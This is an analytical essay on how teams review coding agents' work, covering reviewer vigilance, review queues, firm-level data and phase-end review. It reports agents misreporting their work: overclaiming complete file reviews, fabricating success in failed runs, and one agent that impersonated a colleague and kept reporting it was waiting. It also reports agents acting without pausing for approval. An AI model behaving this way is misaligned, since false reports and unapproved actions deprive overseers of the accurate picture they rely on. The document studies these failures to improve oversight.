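The checklist was based on the agent's record, with no check that the record was correct. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the checklist also marked it as complete. A summary written this way can save a reviewer time, but it can't reveal errors in the record, and the same would be true for code.

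### Why attention slips

Psychologists have studied two effects that could make people worse at checking every item. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting occasional signals the longer they watch for them. The other is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In one of Mackworth's vigilance experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock-like hand and reported its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025) write in *The vigilance decrement* that people had become clearly worse at detecting these steps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

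Researchers still disagree about what changes when people start to miss more signals. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, use signal detection theory to explain the two main possibilities. People may become less able to tell a signal from background noise (lower sensitivity), in which case they also raise more false alarms. Or they may need more evidence before they report a signal (a stricter criterion), in which case they raise fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop attending for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the two changes.

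The evidence suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their criterion shifts, meaning that they become more inclined to answer that no target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift of this kind when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity, which is the ability to tell whether a target is present. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

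*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 as one set, so half of the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the same cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare.

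Boredom may connect the two effects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked people whether they had been thinking about the search. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

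### Do these effects apply to code review?

Code review differs from vigilance experiments such as watching a clock hand, in which signals quickly disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical images, which stay on the screen until the examiner moves on. Code stays there too, and a reviewer can run it, ask questions or take a break. There is little field evidence even for jobs that more closely resemble the experiments. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four earlier ones in real workplaces. One of the four found a decrement in radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes, while another found none among 16 operators.

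The low-prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over, because it also appears when people control how long they look. In the running example, 3% of artifacts have faults, which is within the 2% to 5% range of target rates used in most of the experiments. But the effect may be weaker in code review than in many laboratory tasks, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people received feedback after every decision, and reviewers seldom learn straight away whether they were right. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

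There are some hints from software. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like a vigilance decrement, although habit could produce the same pattern. In the Chromium OS data, developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss security defects, but they may also have reviewed harder changes.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. A reviewer who has just seen a failure may expect another and look harder. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. None of these studies varied how often faults occurred in code, so none directly tested the low-prevalence effect.

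The rarity of faults doesn't fully explain why reviewers miss them, either. Two-thirds of the tasks in that study contained a fault, and participants still left most of the silent ones in place. A reviewer who doesn't know that back-to-back classes should remain separate will miss the mistake however alert they are.

If the low-prevalence effect does apply, it will be difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that were tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts with many targets and feedback increased detection. They also increased false alarms, which in code review would mean sending more sound work back.

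### Other reasons to review every artifact

Checking every item can still be useful when reviewers catch few faults, because finding faults is only part of what they do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared review comments by people and by AI agents. More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. People did this too, but they also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions and 16.6% of the agents'.

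This shared knowledge helps when something breaks later or someone has to change the code. It is part of why one of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads line by line.

Requiring a person's approval also makes it clear who is responsible for a change. But people can approve a change without understanding it. One participant in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues reported understanding the expected output but not all of the implementation, and so accepted the code and ran the tests. The researchers conclude that final approval alone isn't enough for meaningful responsibility. Reviewing every item offers the benefits of shared knowledge and clear responsibility only if reviewers have time to understand what they approve.

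Checking every item also helps the team locate faults, and this advantage depends less on careful reading. When a reviewer rejects one artifact, the team knows where the problem is, and no other work depends on it yet. If the review comes after ten artifacts, somebody has to find out which one introduced the fault and which of the others depend on it. Checking every item saves this time only for faults that the reviewer notices.

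### When more checks catch less

Checking more often can both help and hinder detection. Each check covers less work, so it should be easier. Zhou and colleagues' participants confirmed results faster when they only had to look at the latest steps, and the Chromium OS reviewers did better on changes that touched fewer directories. But more frequent checks also mean more approvals in a day, most of them for work with nothing wrong. If reviewers then become less attentive, they will find a smaller share of the faults in each check.

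In the running example, even a small loss of attention can cancel the time saved by checking more often. Suppose each check finds half of the faults present, and later checks may find the rest. By the earlier formula, checking and rework take about 260 minutes over the whole build if the team checks after every ten artifacts. They take about 250 minutes if it checks after every five and the detection rate stays at 50%.

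If the extra checks push the detection rate below about 46%, the shorter interval takes more work overall. Below about 29%, it also leads to more rework, because reviewers miss each fault so many more times that the shorter gap between checks no longer makes up for it. The drop in Anthropic's experiment was proportionally much steeper than a fall to either level, but it came after dozens of quick prompts rather than eight reviews of finished code.

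## What happens when agents produce more than people can review

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer starts as soon as an artifact is ready. In most teams, the artifact first waits behind others. As reviewers get busier, this wait grows much faster than their workload.

### How waiting time grows

Let u be the share of review capacity in use. If a reviewer sets aside two hours a day and receives an hour and a half of work on an average day, u is 0.75. A quarter of the review time is spare, but a queue still forms because pull requests arrive unevenly. The reviewer may have nothing to read one morning and five pull requests the next, and can't use the idle morning to get ahead.

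The standard single-server model, M/M/1, assumes that submissions arrive at random, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary randomly around an average. Suppose a new submission finds N others ahead of it on average, including the one under review. It waits for N reviews and then has its own, so it spends N + 1 review times in the system. New work arrives at a rate of u submissions per review time, so u(N + 1) newer ones are there when it leaves. In a stable queue, a submission leaves as many behind it as it found, on average, so N = u(N + 1). Solving for N gives

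average wait = u/(1 − u) × average review time

| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, in review times | Average wait with 20-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 hour |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 hours |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.975 | 39 | 13 hours |

If a team receiving work at 0.75 of its reviewing capacity gets 30% more submissions, the ratio rises to 0.975 and the average wait becomes 13 times as long. Waits are measured in hours of reviewing time, so a 13-hour wait lasts six and a half working days for someone who reviews for two hours a day. If submissions rise by a third or more, work arrives at least as fast as the reviewer can finish it, and the queue has no stable length.

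The formula gives the average the queue eventually settles at. At six reviews a day, a team at 0.975 would take well over a year to get close to that average, so delays can keep growing long after the team adopts an agent.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than in the model. They would be half as long if every review took exactly 20 minutes, but they get longer if an agent submits its work in bursts. At the same u, waits are shorter when several reviewers share a queue and any of them can review any change.

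At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents, according to Wang (2026) in *Code review bottlenecks*. The engineers felt much faster but merged only slightly more pull requests. In the model, if a team starts at 75% of its review capacity, only about 24% more work raises its average wait by the same factor.

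A queue also changes how review arrangements compare. In the running example, the build goes through the queue 40 times under per-artifact review and four times under phase-end review. Suppose the agent stops at each gate and most of the queue is other projects' work. A one-hour wait at each gate then adds 40 hours to the build under per-artifact review and four under phase-end review. With a 13-hour wait, the delays are 520 and 52 hours.

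The agent could carry on instead, but then it builds on work that nobody has checked. If it finishes ten more artifacts while each one waits for review, the expected rework over the build is about 116 minutes, even if reviewers catch every fault. That compares with 12 minutes if they review each artifact immediately and about 60 if they review each phase promptly. The team still spends 800 minutes on 40 checks, and expects more rework than it would with four prompt ones.

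### Evidence from hundreds of firms

Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), measured how review changes when whole firms adopt coding agents. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' code changes, tasks, meetings and use of AI tools. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events recorded between January 2021 and March 2026.

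Firms adopted the tools at different times. The economists compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or never did, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. This isolates the effect of adoption only if the two groups would have changed similarly without it. Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilot projects delay adoption by amounts that have little to do with a firm's growth.

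After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved tasks in Jira, a task-tracking program, since a task is resolved once its code is live. They found no significant increase in resolved tasks and could rule out an increase above 12%. The tasks didn't seem to have grown, based on a machine-learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer.

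A November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms. According to Woodruff's (2026) summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, lines of code rose 44%, pull requests 35.7% and resolved tasks 13.7%. Chen and Stratton call the last figure borderline. It is higher than the 12% they had ruled out in August, so the case that agents add nothing to finished work is now weaker. But finished work still grew well under half as fast as pull requests.

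Pull requests also took 56.1% longer to get approval. They waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they began. Comments per change rose 38.6%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

This delay is far smaller than the thirteenfold one in the model, partly because firms didn't hold review capacity fixed. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on reviewing rose 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell 22.7%. Firms can move only a limited number of people into reviewing, since people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and that familiarity takes time to build. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the August version, describes a project from the economists' interviews where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked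 at a junior colleague's work about once a week.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also find that gains in coding shrink by the time software is released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work replaces little of the human work that goes with it. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

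### More code or worse drafts?

Reviewers' workload depends on how many changes arrive, how long each review takes and how often changes come back for another review. Agents can affect all three. Suppose reviewers send back 20% of what they see, so each change needs 1.25 reviews on average. If weaker drafts raise that share to 30%, each change needs about 1.43. A team that was using 75% of its review capacity would then use about 86%, and its average wait would double from three times the length of a review to six times, even with no extra submissions. If submissions also rose 30%, the team could no longer keep up.

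The remedy for a review backlog depends on its cause. A team with too many good changes needs more review capacity, while a team with poor drafts would do better to improve them before review.

Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which suggests that drafts got worse. Pipeline Mag reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed about the same size. If review labour grew 43.4% and pull requests only 35.7%, as the November estimates suggest, reviewers had slightly more time for each pull request, and with equally good drafts the queue should have become shorter. This is rough arithmetic on separately estimated averages, but it suggests that the number of pull requests doesn't fully explain the queue.

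Reviewers' own accounts are more mixed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers how their reviews had changed since AI-assisted coding began. Oversized pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Subtly incorrect code had become more common for 40% and less common for 26%. Developers were evenly split on whether missing test evidence had become more or less common, but 47% said pull request descriptions lacked needed context less often, while 20% said more often.

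Stricter reviewers would also request more changes, even if the drafts were as good as before. Requiring senior approval lengthens the queue by itself. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that imposed this rule on all AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

Observational data can't fully separate these explanations, because a firm that adopts agents may also change its approval rules, staffing and the work it assigns around the same time. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, lists other reasons why faster coding might not raise output. Work may be waiting for requirements or testing, engineers may spend the time they save cleaning up old code, and companies may give AI mostly low-risk tasks. To measure the effect of draft quality alone, a firm would have to put changes by agents and people in one queue, hide who wrote each one and keep the approval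 rules fixed.

### Slower reviews or shallower ones

When reviewers can't keep up, a team can let the queue grow or approve changes with less scrutiny. At Meta, the queue grew as developers produced more code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that over a year the significant lines of code in each change merged by a person rose 105.9%, and changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. The researchers attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta now lets an automated system approve some lower-risk changes.

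At another company, reviews seem to have become lighter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but each reviewer's load also doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

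The rates of reverts (undoing a merged change) and follow-up fixes stayed flat. This is only mildly reassuring, because both measures count only faults that somebody noticed, and unnoticed faults could have increased without affecting either. Approval without comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points.

Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew that claim after reading the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which found that reviews became slower and drew more comments. Woodruff still has two doubts about the results: firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and bug reports are a poor measure of outages.

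In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers said that since AI-assisted coding began, they more often felt their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, while 19% felt this less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush wanted an approval rather than a review.

### Whether AI reviewers help people keep up

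Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with very heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. More than three times as many people agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews was difficult. Fifty-six percent said it had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier.

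Most respondents (82%) had tried using AI to review code, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But none of the four measures of using or encountering AI review was associated with less difficulty in keeping up, and people who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty.

This suggests that a team can adopt AI review widely and still struggle with the volume. It doesn't mean that AI review causes the difficulty. Overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it, and one interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The survey also had few people to compare with, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

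AI reviewers also create work for developers. When developers saw AI comments on a pull request, 89% checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half said the comments missed important issues at least half the time.

The developers also picked the strategies they had found most helpful, apart from AI review itself. These were the top five, plus a limit on the size of changes:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
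|---|---|---|
| The author reviews the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| The author explains the intent and the decisions made | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

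This ranking favors common strategies because people chose from those they had come across. About six in ten people who had come across a size limit put it in their top two, compared with fewer than four in ten for the rule that changes must be ready.

Most of these strategies either shorten each review or reduce the number of changes that come back. The author's own review may matter more now that agents write so much of the code. In the survey, 49% of developers said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, and 26% said less often. An author who has to review a change before submitting it must at least find out what the agent did. The rankings are opinions, though, and only 9% of those invited took the survey.

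### Should people still read most of the code?

Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that asking developers to review more isn't sustainable. In earlier research by Houck and others, developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spends six to ten hours a week on it, which is 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week.

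Organisations disagree about whether people should review agents' code. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which develops a Linux operating system. Both sets of guidelines require a person to review every pull request.

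People who want to move human checks away from the code argue that human judgment is more valuable in the design. One engineering manager who was interviewed tells the team that "your baby is the [design] document, not the code itself." At the company, 71% of developers said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

This works if tests and automated reviewers can catch errors in the work people no longer read. In the invoice example, they don't. A design document that says "add 10% tax" looks correct, but it doesn't show that the agent rounds the tax on each item. Somebody would have to think of the rounding rule in advance and state it in the document.

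Another response is to produce less code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* uses data from GitClear, a code-analytics company, to estimate that developers are generating about four times as much code for roughly a tenth more value. Osmani adds that a person still has to review all of that code. Even the gain in value may arise partly because stronger developers are more likely to use AI. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, capping the size of each change and having developers review the code they generate before anyone else does.

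Woodruff also sees the bottleneck as a safeguard, with reviewers catching poor code and sending it back. That probably explains part of the gap between code written and tasks finished. Some of the gap could also come from good work still waiting for review, or from code that nobody needed.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code, but 62% of developers in the survey agreed that reviews felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Developers were split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One interviewee hesitated to automate review fully because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product." A team that stops reading code needs another way to keep that understanding. How much reading it can safely give up also depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, as in the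 earlier contrast between an internal test product and payroll software.

Firms will also have a strong financial reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by raising the threshold for automatic approval or setting targets for merge times. Approval times would fall whether reviewers had become more efficient or had stopped reading. To tell the difference, a team could plant known faults in the review queue or audit a sample of approved changes.

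## Review at the end of each phase

A team that can't keep up with its review queue can review the work at the end of each phase instead of after every artifact. In the running example, the reviewer then looks at ten artifacts together, along with the plan they were supposed to follow.

### What the reviewer receives and decides

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* describes one version of the procedure. (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle, the path from an idea to a running product.) Each stage ends with a file in the project's version history, and the next stage starts from that file. For the invoice export, the first file would explain in plain language what customers need. A specification comes next, then a plan, then the code and its tests. A particular person decides at each stage. The product owner accepts the specification, an engineer approves the plan (or a technical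 lead if the change is risky), and the code's owner approves the finished change.

The plan lists the files that will change, the order of the work and the tests that will check that the change works. Anthropic advises engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options the agent rejected. They should keep revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could build from it. If the agent later departs from the plan, it should update the plan along with the code so a reviewer can compare the two.

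At the end of the building phase, the reviewer needs the approved plan, the combined changes, the test results, the agent's summary and a list of open assumptions. The list makes it easy to question an assumption such as "tax is rounded on each item", which a reviewer could easily overlook in a thousand lines of code.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, tested how much knowing the requirements helps a checker. They showed a model the first part of an agent's run and asked whether the run had already gone wrong beyond recovery. The model spotted 18.2% of the runs that had when it was given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it was also given the core requirements. For failures that began when the agent ignored a stated requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. The model still missed most failures, but a person who sees only code and test results lacks the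 information that helped it.

The reviewer can make one of four decisions:

- Proceed: the work is good enough to build on, and someone takes responsibility for settling each open assumption.
- Return: the agent fixes specific faults, and the reviewer looks again before the next phase.
- Narrow the scope: the team keeps what works and postpones the rest. It might release the export for invoices in one currency and leave foreign currencies for later.
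- Roll back: the team discards work back to the last sound version and corrects whatever misled the agent before starting again.

Returning work to the agent is reasonable when the fault is contained, but it is a poor choice when the agent misunderstood the task early on. Jarmak says the agent's plan, choice of files and half-finished code may all still reflect that misunderstanding, so the mistake keeps recurring after each correction. Jarmak cites simulations of more than 200,000 conversations, in which models did 39% worse on average when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. Those models had no tools or tests to expose a misreading, so the figure may not apply to coding agents.

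For a fresh start, Jarmak recommends one document with the current requirements, a record of the state of the code and its test results, and an instruction about what to do next. The agent may draft these, but it shouldn't be the only judge of what to keep.

### Faults that appear only in the whole

Suppose one artifact in the invoice export supplies amounts in cents, and another writes the same numbers to the file as dollars. Each matches its own description and passes its own tests. Together they turn a $10 invoice into a $1,000 one. Someone who reviews them on different days could easily miss this, but running one real invoice through the whole export would reveal it.

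The plan can also solve the wrong problem. Customers may want a file that their accounting software can import, while the plan calls for a printable PDF. All ten artifacts could then pass their individual reviews and still be useless to those customers.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person approving each action might have stopped the renaming. But the first "still waiting" report would have seemed reasonable, and a reviewer could tell only from the accumulated record that the agent was making no progress.

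These examples show that the advantage exists, but not how large it is. Researchers could measure it by planting mismatches in a build and comparing reviewers who see one artifact at a time with reviewers who see the whole phase.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts out of habit and review plans more carefully, though there are other possible explanations. If Anthropic is right, a team short of review time should spend more of it on plans.

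Plans may be worse than commands. Most commands are routine, while a plan depends on interpreting what the user wants. Plans are also more a matter of taste, so a user may reject a sound one because they prefer a different library or a smaller change. Rejection can be a normal part of planning too, since engineers following the playbook are supposed to keep revising. If Anthropic counts every version, a plan that needs two revisions adds two rejections and one approval, even though the review worked as intended.

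Size alone could explain the gap, even if users read plans no more carefully than prompts. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for users to reject it. If they objected to each decision independently at the 3% rate they apply to prompts, they would reject a plan with 16 decisions about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39).

The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the explanation that people approve prompts out of habit. Testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so people can't be rejecting so few prompts only because most are harmless. Anthropic reports no similar test with flaws planted in plans. The 39% is therefore evidence that people often ask for changes to plans, but it doesn't measure what share of bad plans they catch. Even a change made for taste takes less work at this point than after the agent has built everything.

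### Where faults enter a long run

Close attention to plans is most valuable if serious faults start early. Wang and colleagues looked for where the failure began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, and a few were programming tasks. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the full record and noted the earliest fault that led to the failure, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and which controls could have reached it.

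In the 88 question-answering runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the fault to the final failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 40 faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, such as a lookup the agent never performed. In 13 runs the fault was present from the start, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task.

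Agents kept and reused the mistaken information in 74 runs. Typically, one agent drew a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistaken information before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer who reads only the finished output would miss such evidence.

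Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. At the median, the decisive error came at step 7, the first visible sign appeared around step 16, and the run ended at step 27. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the agent's surroundings. In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed without any message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and found out 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

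Neither study measures how often early faults make a run fail, and agents recover from many of them. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. People checked every label in that study, but its agents used models from 2025. Wang and colleagues did not have people check their annotations, but in 52 of the 88 runs the starting point they identified was within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked earlier.

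The 18% figure suggests checking the agent's understanding before each large piece of work, as well as at the start of the project. It doesn't mean that faults cluster around artifact 7, because a run is also much smaller than the 40-artifact build. An agent might complete one artifact in a run.

### Which controls reach these faults

Wang and colleagues also recorded every kind of control that could have detected the fault and reached the affected information. Several controls could apply to the same run.

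| Control | Runs it could have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence the agents left unused | 70 |
| The team fixes the task and its limits at the start | 64 |
| The agent checks its beliefs against the real files or websites | 41 |
| A rule stops runs that make no progress | 38 |
| Every stored fact has a recorded source | 36 |
| A person reviews the work | 31 |
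| Tests | 20 |
| The system saves and restores the agent's state | 1 |

These are a model's judgments about what might have helped, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The figure for human review is especially hard to interpret because no people took part in the recorded runs. A person who read the unused evidence would do the same work as the independent judge in the top row.

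Saving the agent's state comes last because a saved copy doesn't detect faults. If someone had known where the fault began, restoring the agent's state to just before that point would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. A team that rolls back therefore has to find out whether the plan caused the fault.

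An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, but no response fully removed the mistaken information. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind the problem. A reviewer who returns the invoice export should therefore point to the wrong invoice and also say "round the tax on the total, not on each item."

### The cost of a larger batch

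A person who reviews at the end of a phase has ten artifacts to read at once, and the Chromium OS reviews suggest that faults are harder to find in changes that spread more widely.

Diagnosis also takes longer. If the invoice total is wrong, any of the ten artifacts could be the cause. A team that saved a version after each artifact, and has a test that exposes the fault, can use binary search. It tests the version saved after artifact 5, then the middle version of whichever half introduced the fault, and repeats this until one artifact is left. With ten artifacts, this takes at most four tests.

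The search finds where the problem first appeared, which may not be where to fix it. In the cents-and-dollars example, it would point to whichever artifact came second, although the team could change either one. If no test exposes the fault, someone has to read the code. The reviewer also can't stop after finding one cause, because in 34 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure.

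The team then has to undo the work that depends on the fault. With a record of which artifacts use which others, the team can avoid discarding sound work.

The end of a phase is a convenient time to show reviewers what they missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. They fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

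### Where to put the boundaries

A team should put one boundary after the plan, when a correction only means editing a document. Zhou and colleagues found that intermediate checks saved the most time on early errors, which supports this placement. The team should put another boundary before extensive work that depends on earlier decisions, such as building six features around a new data format.

The team also needs a phase boundary before any step it can't undo. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, includes cases where an agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. The work took several steps, so someone could in principle have intervened, but no one did in time. In Anthropic's playbook, a script blocks the command that makes software live unless someone has authorised the release.

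Evenly spaced checks can miss these points. Suppose the first four artifacts in the running example settle the requirements, data format and tax rules, and each has a 12% chance of a fault. The other 36 each have a 2% chance, so the average build still has 1.2 faults. After artifact 35, the agent emails the first real invoices to customers.

Assume that every check finds every fault, that the team redoes the faulty artifact and all later ones up to the check, and that each takes ten minutes to redo. Here are three ways to place four checks:

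| Checks after artifacts | Average rework (minutes) | Chance that an unreviewed fault is present when the emails go out |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 78 | 10% |
| 4, 16, 28, 40 | 59 | 13% |
| 4, 20, 35, 40 | 66 | 0% |

Moving the first check forward saves about 19 minutes of rework, but the last check still comes after the emails. The third schedule takes seven minutes more than the second and is the only one in which someone reviews all the work before customers receive it. Real reviewers miss faults, so with them the risk wouldn't be zero.

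Many teams have reviewed agents' work much more often than once a phase. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems between July 28 and October 29, 2025. Of the 60 systems whose builders answered this question, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. A step is usually one action, so even ten steps may not complete an artifact.

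In interviews, teams said they limited the number of steps because of the difficulty of the problem, unpredictable planning and delays. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed rates, and many respondents probably came from their professional networks. The survey, now more than a year old, shows how cautious teams were in 2025, but not that ten steps was the best limit.

### Relying on the agent's summary

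A reviewer with ten artifacts to check will be tempted to read the agent's summary and skim the rest. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how accurate such summaries are. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They then compared each report with the log of the files the agent had opened.

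In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had read one distinctive line of it. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In about two-thirds of the misleading reports, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in the others it didn't mention the unread files.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew about the gap. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, and newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the rates may not apply to everyday work.

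An agent's summary may be least reliable when its work has gone most wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. Even an honest report that an agent checked its work may be weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases on average. Many wrong results still got through, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

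The summary still helps reviewers decide where to look, provided the evidence comes from somewhere else. The build system can attach the full test output, which is safer than letting the agent paste it in. A log of tool calls can show which files the agent opened. For a bug fix, Anthropic recommends writing a failing test before the repair begins and preventing the agent from editing that test. The summary should list every departure from the plan and give a source for each assumption or mark it as unverified.

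None of this would expose the missing cent if the agent based the test on its own misunderstanding. To catch it, the reviewer needs an expected answer from someone else. If the accounts department supplied a few invoices with the correct totals, including one for three items at $3.33 with 10% tax, the error would show up the first time anyone tested the software against them.

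## Calling a person only when something fails

The build system can also stop and call a person when a check against the accounts department's invoices fails. If it calls people only when it detects a failure, work that triggers no such signal goes into use without review.

### From the signal back to work

Work should pause when a test fails, an outside monitor raises an alert, or the agent reports that it is unsure. A person should then decide what to do, and the agent should restart safely.

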